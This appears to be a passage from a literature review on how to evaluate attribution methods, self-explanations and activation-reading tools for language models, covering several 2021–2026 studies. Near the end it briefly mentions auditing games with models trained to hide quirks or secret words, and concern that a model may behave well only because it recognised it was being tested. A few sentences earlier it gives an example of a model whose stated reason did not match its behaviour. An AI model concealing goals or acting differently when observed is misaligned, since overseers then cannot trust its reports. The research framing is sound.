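Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better than token attributions. That holds for the best method of each kind, but not for pairwise methods in general. Archipelago came last on both sets of HotpotQA questions, and attention attribution scored below LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the yes/no questions.

The researchers suggest that LAtAttr did best on the yes/no questions because interactions between tokens matter so much in this task. But the rule for *f* adds up every pair that contains a property token, so it makes no difference to *f* whether "German" is linked to "Germany" or to a comma. In effect, the rule turns LAtAttr back into a token attribution that measures how much the property tokens take part in the model's attention. The yes/no result is good evidence that LAtAttr measures this well, but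 we can't conclude much from it about whether knowing the pairs helps.

LAtAttr also differs from LIME and SHAP in that it never deletes a word, which could explain the result just as well. Archipelago, which produces pairs by deleting nearly all the words, did worst.

Pairs may still be useful to a person. For the question about the government position held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, LAtAttr's strongest link joined "what government position" in the question to "United States Ambassador" in the passage. A reader can see that the model was matching a job to a job and making little use of the film. This is one example that the researchers chose to show, and the test cannot measure this kind of usefulness.

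### Sensitivity to paragraph order

All seven methods miss the effect of paragraph order because they score words or pairs of words, which stay the same when the paragraphs are reordered. Ye and colleagues suspected that the effect came from the positional embeddings, the numbers a transformer uses to represent each token's position in the input.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, give those numbers a score of their own. They work with layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that starts from the output and passes credit back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Earlier versions for transformers gave no credit to position. In a model that adds a positional embedding *P* to each token's word embedding *E*, the new rule splits the credit *R* that arrives at their sum in proportion to each part:

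$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P + E + \epsilon}\, R$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Bakish and colleagues have other rules for models that add position information inside the attention step, as many recent language models do.

An *f* for paragraph order is now conceivable, such as the share of credit that goes to position. But the method's final output adds positional credit and word credit into one score per token, so a reader would have to keep the two separate. Its published tests on text remove tokens and measure the effect on the output, so they do not show whether positional credit predicts what happens when paragraphs move.

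### A proof that popular methods can fail

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at questions about how a model responds to changes in its input. This seems to conflict with the score of 72% on the yes/no questions.

The proof covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its average output on a baseline, such as a blank input. It is linear if, when the model only adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature gets the score its own contribution would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

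When a model has one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, the output at the real value minus the output at the baseline. If the model is flat around *x* but has a very different output at *x′*, the feature gets a large score even though small changes to it do nothing. If the model is steep around *x* but has the same output at *x′* as at *x*, the feature scores zero even though small changes to it matter a great deal. The score depends on the output at a distant baseline, but the question is how the model behaves near *x*. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this construction to inputs with many features. For any behavior near *x* and any score, they can build a model that has both.

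It follows that no rule for reading the scores can reliably separate two rival behaviors. If sensitivity is how often the rule detects a behavior that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behavior is absent, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin flip already achieves equality.

However, both rates are the worst across a large class of models. A rule could work on almost every network that anyone trains and still fail this standard because of a few strange ones. Ye and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on one trained RoBERTa model, across 50 questions. Their result is compatible with the theorem, but the theorem means there is no guarantee that the 72% will carry over to another model.

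Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel. One reason the same methods did better on HotpotQA may be that a word stating someone's nationality is a much bigger part of an input than a pixel is.

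The theorem doesn't cover LAtAttr, since LAtAttr scores attention links and its scores need not add up to the output. That doesn't show that LAtAttr is more dependable on a new model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that anyone with a definite question change the input and run the model. For a yes/no question from HotpotQA, this takes three extra runs and gives the label *z* with certainty. The only practical use an attribution might have here is to suggest which change to try.

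### A later comparison of tokens and pairs

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares token and pairwise attributions on two other tasks. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it makes the same kind of decision about a claim and a piece of evidence. LAtAttr is one of the paper's pairwise methods, and Integrated Gradients is its token counterpart.

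To measure simulatability, they trained a second model to reproduce the first model's answers, with an explanation (the top-scoring tokens or pairs) added to its input. They then compared it with one trained without explanations. The table shows the gain in F1 points for two language models (BERT and BART) and two ways of adding the explanation.

| Model and format | SNLI, Integrated Gradients | SNLI, LAtAttr | FEVER, Integrated Gradients | FEVER, LAtAttr |
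|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, marked in the text | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| BERT, listed at the end | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| BART, marked in the text | 5.9 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| BART, listed at the end | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In every comparison, LAtAttr helped more than Integrated Gradients on FEVER and less on SNLI, so whether token pairs beat single tokens seems to depend on the task. Sun and colleagues merged LAtAttr's token pairs into pairs of phrases, which gave the largest gain in seven of the eight combinations.

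This test differs from the 2021 one because the second model gets an explanation of the same input whose answer it has to predict, and the input stays unchanged. An explanation can therefore help by giving the answer away, as the positions of highlighted words did in Jacovi and Goldberg's news-topic experiment. So the SNLI results don't contradict the 2021 finding, and the FEVER results don't confirm it.

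Sun and colleagues also ran an erasure test. When they masked the top-scoring tokens, LAtAttr mostly did worse than picking tokens at random. Ye, Nair and Durrett rejected erasure because of its faults, but a method that found the words a model depends on should still beat random choice.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this comparison without new experiments. A separate study in the thesis, on how language models use the passages they receive, found that token highlights can score well on faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether the model used the passage.

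## Running the same kind of test on later language models

Ye, Nair and Durrett wrote most of their HotpotQA edits by hand and chose which tokens counted toward the factor *f* themselves. This kept the test small. Later researchers have used classifiers and language models for these tasks. Some have also replaced *f* and its threshold with a predictor model, a language model that predicts another model's answer from an explanation.

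### Learning the factor from data

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, build directly on the earlier test. They sort tokens by properties such as part of speech and whether the token is in the question or the passage. For each property *v*, they add up the attribution scores of the set of tokens *Tᵥ* that have it:

$$F_v = \sum_{i \in T_v} s_i$$

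One of these totals is the weight on proper nouns in the question, which is most of what *f* measured on adversarial SQuAD. They gave all the totals to a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) and let it learn which ones matter, rather than choosing that total in advance. They trained it on 500 examples and tested it on the rest, which avoids the inflated scores that come from fitting a threshold to the same labels used for scoring.

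The classifier predicts whether a RoBERTa model's answer is correct. On adversarial SQuAD, a version that used the model's confidence and the token properties but no attributions was right 63.6% of the time, and adding LIME's scores raised this to 70.3%. On two ordinary datasets the gain was about one point, from 71.2% to 72.0% on TriviaQA and from 64.7% to 65.7% on HotpotQA. One likely reason is that the adversarial questions are all designed to mislead the model in the same way, so a single pattern of scores can reveal many errors, while ordinary mistakes have more varied causes.

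This prediction also differs from the 2021 one because nobody edits the input. The result therefore shows that attributions carry some information about a model's errors, but not that they reveal how the model responds to changes in its input.

### Letting a language model write the edits

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, to write the altered inputs. An attribution method first ranks the words in a film review by importance. The researchers blank out the top 10% and have the editor fill the gaps so that the review fits the opposite label. If the tested model's answer doesn't change, they blank out the top 20%, and so on up to 50%. If the attribution is good, changing only a few words should flip the answer.

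They also checked whether the altered texts were natural inputs for the tested model, Gemma-2b, counting a text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the version tuned to follow general instructions, more than 93% of the texts with placeholder tokens failed this check, compared with 1% to 11% of the editors' texts. This supports Ye and colleagues' objection to masking. But for a version fine-tuned to classify reviews, hardly any texts failed, even those with masked words.

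The table gives the average percentage of tokens blanked out with one of the three editors, so lower is better. SST-2 contains film reviews, and AG-News contains news stories in four categories.

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 46.6 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
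| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 46.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

Gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the output is to each token's embedding, did best on the fine-tuned model's film reviews. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did about as well as choosing words at random. The impossibility theorems had shown that both methods can fail. The researchers also used only five steps to approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients, which may have worsened that method's results.

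The gaps shrink for the instruction-tuned model, and on AG-News no method consistently beats random choice across the three editors. The 50% limit may explain some of this. An example whose answer never flips counts as 50, however far it was from flipping, which brings the methods' averages closer together.

Using an editor model makes the test much easier to run, but the test no longer has a stated hypothesis. The attribution determines which words are changed, so the test is closer to an erasure test with fluent replacements. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor might also flip an answer by exploiting a shortcut in the tested model.

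### Replacing the threshold with a predictor

Modern language models can explain their answers in words. These explanations have no token scores to add up, but they can still be tested by asking a reader to use them to predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way.

In the main example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 generates the explanation that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Morocco. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gives the opposite answer. For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, then measured how often readers' inferences matched the tested model's answers. They matched about 80% of the time on yes/no questions. Explanations that people rated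 as more plausible did not lead to more accurate inferences.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the readers always had the explanation. If a model usually answers correctly, a reader who knows the subject can predict many of its answers without it. To account for this, Hase and Bansal had also asked people to predict without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied the same comparison to GPT-4.

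Their 28 participants were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On the same kind of task, the weaker of two language models gained about 30 points on average and the stronger about 15. A predictor model's gain is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation would help a person.

### Comparing attributions with written reasoning

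Researchers can also use a predictor model to compare different kinds of explanation if they first put attributions into words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, each pair about a single passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted a model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first, with and without an explanation of that first answer.

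The attributions came from a version of SHAP adapted to text generation. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| The same evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
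| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The first row is consistent with the 2021 scores because the predictor in this test has less information. In 2021, *f* used the scores of every token relevant to a hypothesis. The predictor here is given only one word, such as "Arthur" as the most important token, and has to guess the answer to a different question.

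The large gains may also come from information about the passage rather than about the model. Hong and Roth describe a predictor that sees the full original input, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. If they used those prompts as printed, an explanation that quotes a sentence gives the predictor part of the passage it otherwise lacks. In one of their examples, GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would date the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. It correctly switched to "no answer" after reading in the model's reasoning that the passage never mentions such an office, which anyone with the passage could have noticed.

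In their own checks, a randomly chosen sentence added about 4 points for Llama, well below the 17 for the top-scoring one, so the choice of sentence matters. But when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, the gain from the top sentence fell to 4 points, while the gain from reasoning fell only from 24 to 18. Oddly, adding the top token to the same sentence also nearly halves the gain for Llama. The sentence result seems to depend heavily on the predictor and the wording.

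The reasoning result is more robust, but much of the benefit isn't specific to the model. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when predicting Llama and an average of 18 when predicting the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit comes from information that also helps predict other models' answers.

### Self-explanations and real records

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take realistic counterfactuals from tables of real records instead of writing them. The records describe, for example, patients who may have heart disease or employees who may quit. They pair each record with another that differs in at most two features. A model predicts the outcome for the first record and explains its prediction. Five predictor models then guess what the first model will predict for the second record.

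Their measure takes account of how much room there was to improve:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For example, if predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation would add 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, so NSG would be 30%.

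Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, self-explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Every model's explanations helped on average, though not on every dataset.

For the ten models whose figures Mayne and colleagues list, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

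They also tested whether a model has special knowledge of itself, by replacing its explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. NSG was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanation and fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points after the swap, so the other model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit to the predictor seems to come from reading a sensible discussion of the case.

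### Finding behaviors and their causes automatically

The records in that study all pose simple yes/no questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from real conversations with chatbots and let a language model look for behavior worth explaining. Their procedure for building test data has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that detects the behavior.
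3. Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
4. A language model judges how well the experiments support Opus's explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported cases.

In one case, parameter names misled Gemma-3-27B about a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. After Opus renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did hardly helped.

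The researchers turn such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the claims that fall in between. The label corresponds to *z* in the 2021 test, but it is based on repeated answers, which matters for models that can answer the same prompt differently each time. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because Opus had judged each edit worth trying.

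Karvonen and colleagues had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B after removing those with vague causes, results that did not repeat, or edits that changed several things at once. Each investigation cost about $2. The 2021 paper had 376 counterfactual sets in all.

### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about them. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into a small set of labeled features.

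The predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions, it could also query one tool up to five times. The table shows the AUC for Gemma-3-27B, where guessing scores 50.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
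| GPT-5.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 74.6 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B. They still didn't help when the researchers allowed more queries, kept the claims they had filtered out, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools' outputs changed predictions, but the good and bad changes roughly canceled out. In one bad case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, by copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma's knowledge of celebrities and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the conversation, the predictor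 had leaned toward the right answer.

The descriptions tended to mention both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior without connecting them. A language model checked the autoencoder's output for each of 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other in three cases.

Self-explanations did no better on these claims. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained their own behavior without special training, and their explanations did not help predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ from Mayne's because the tasks differ, since explaining the classification of a patient record is different from explaining an odd mistake in an open-ended conversation.

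The same kinds of tools had done well in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and an investigator tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeed there because the quirk appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt, which gives the investigator something to look for. In their own test, the cause is a feature of the prompt, which the predictor already has. The predictor still has to determine whether that feature produced the behavior, and the tools rarely show this.

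### Why not just run the counterfactual?

Anyone who can query a model can make the edit and see what happens, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. Karvonen and colleagues agree that predicting the result has no use in itself. They didn't let the tools alter the model's input or activations, because that would amount to running the experiment or something close to it.

The researchers defend the test as a proxy for questions that no experiment can settle cleanly. For example, developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested, even if it never said so. Developers already use activation-reading tools on such questions, but they have no way to check the answers. The researchers argue that if a tool cannot explain behavior whose cause is known, that is a bad sign for cases where the cause is hidden.

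The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of case are. When the cause is in the prompt, a capable predictor can do well from the conversation alone, so a tool adds little. If a model recognizes a test without saying so, the conversation may contain no sign of it, and activations could be more informative. The auditing games suggest that this can happen. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against using these tools to explain how a model reacts to its prompt than against using them to detect something the model does not say.

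A tool might also be useful for suggesting which edit to try. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to a cause. They described each behavior to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but a tool that suggests hypotheses has to improve on a list of guesses that takes almost no effort to produce.
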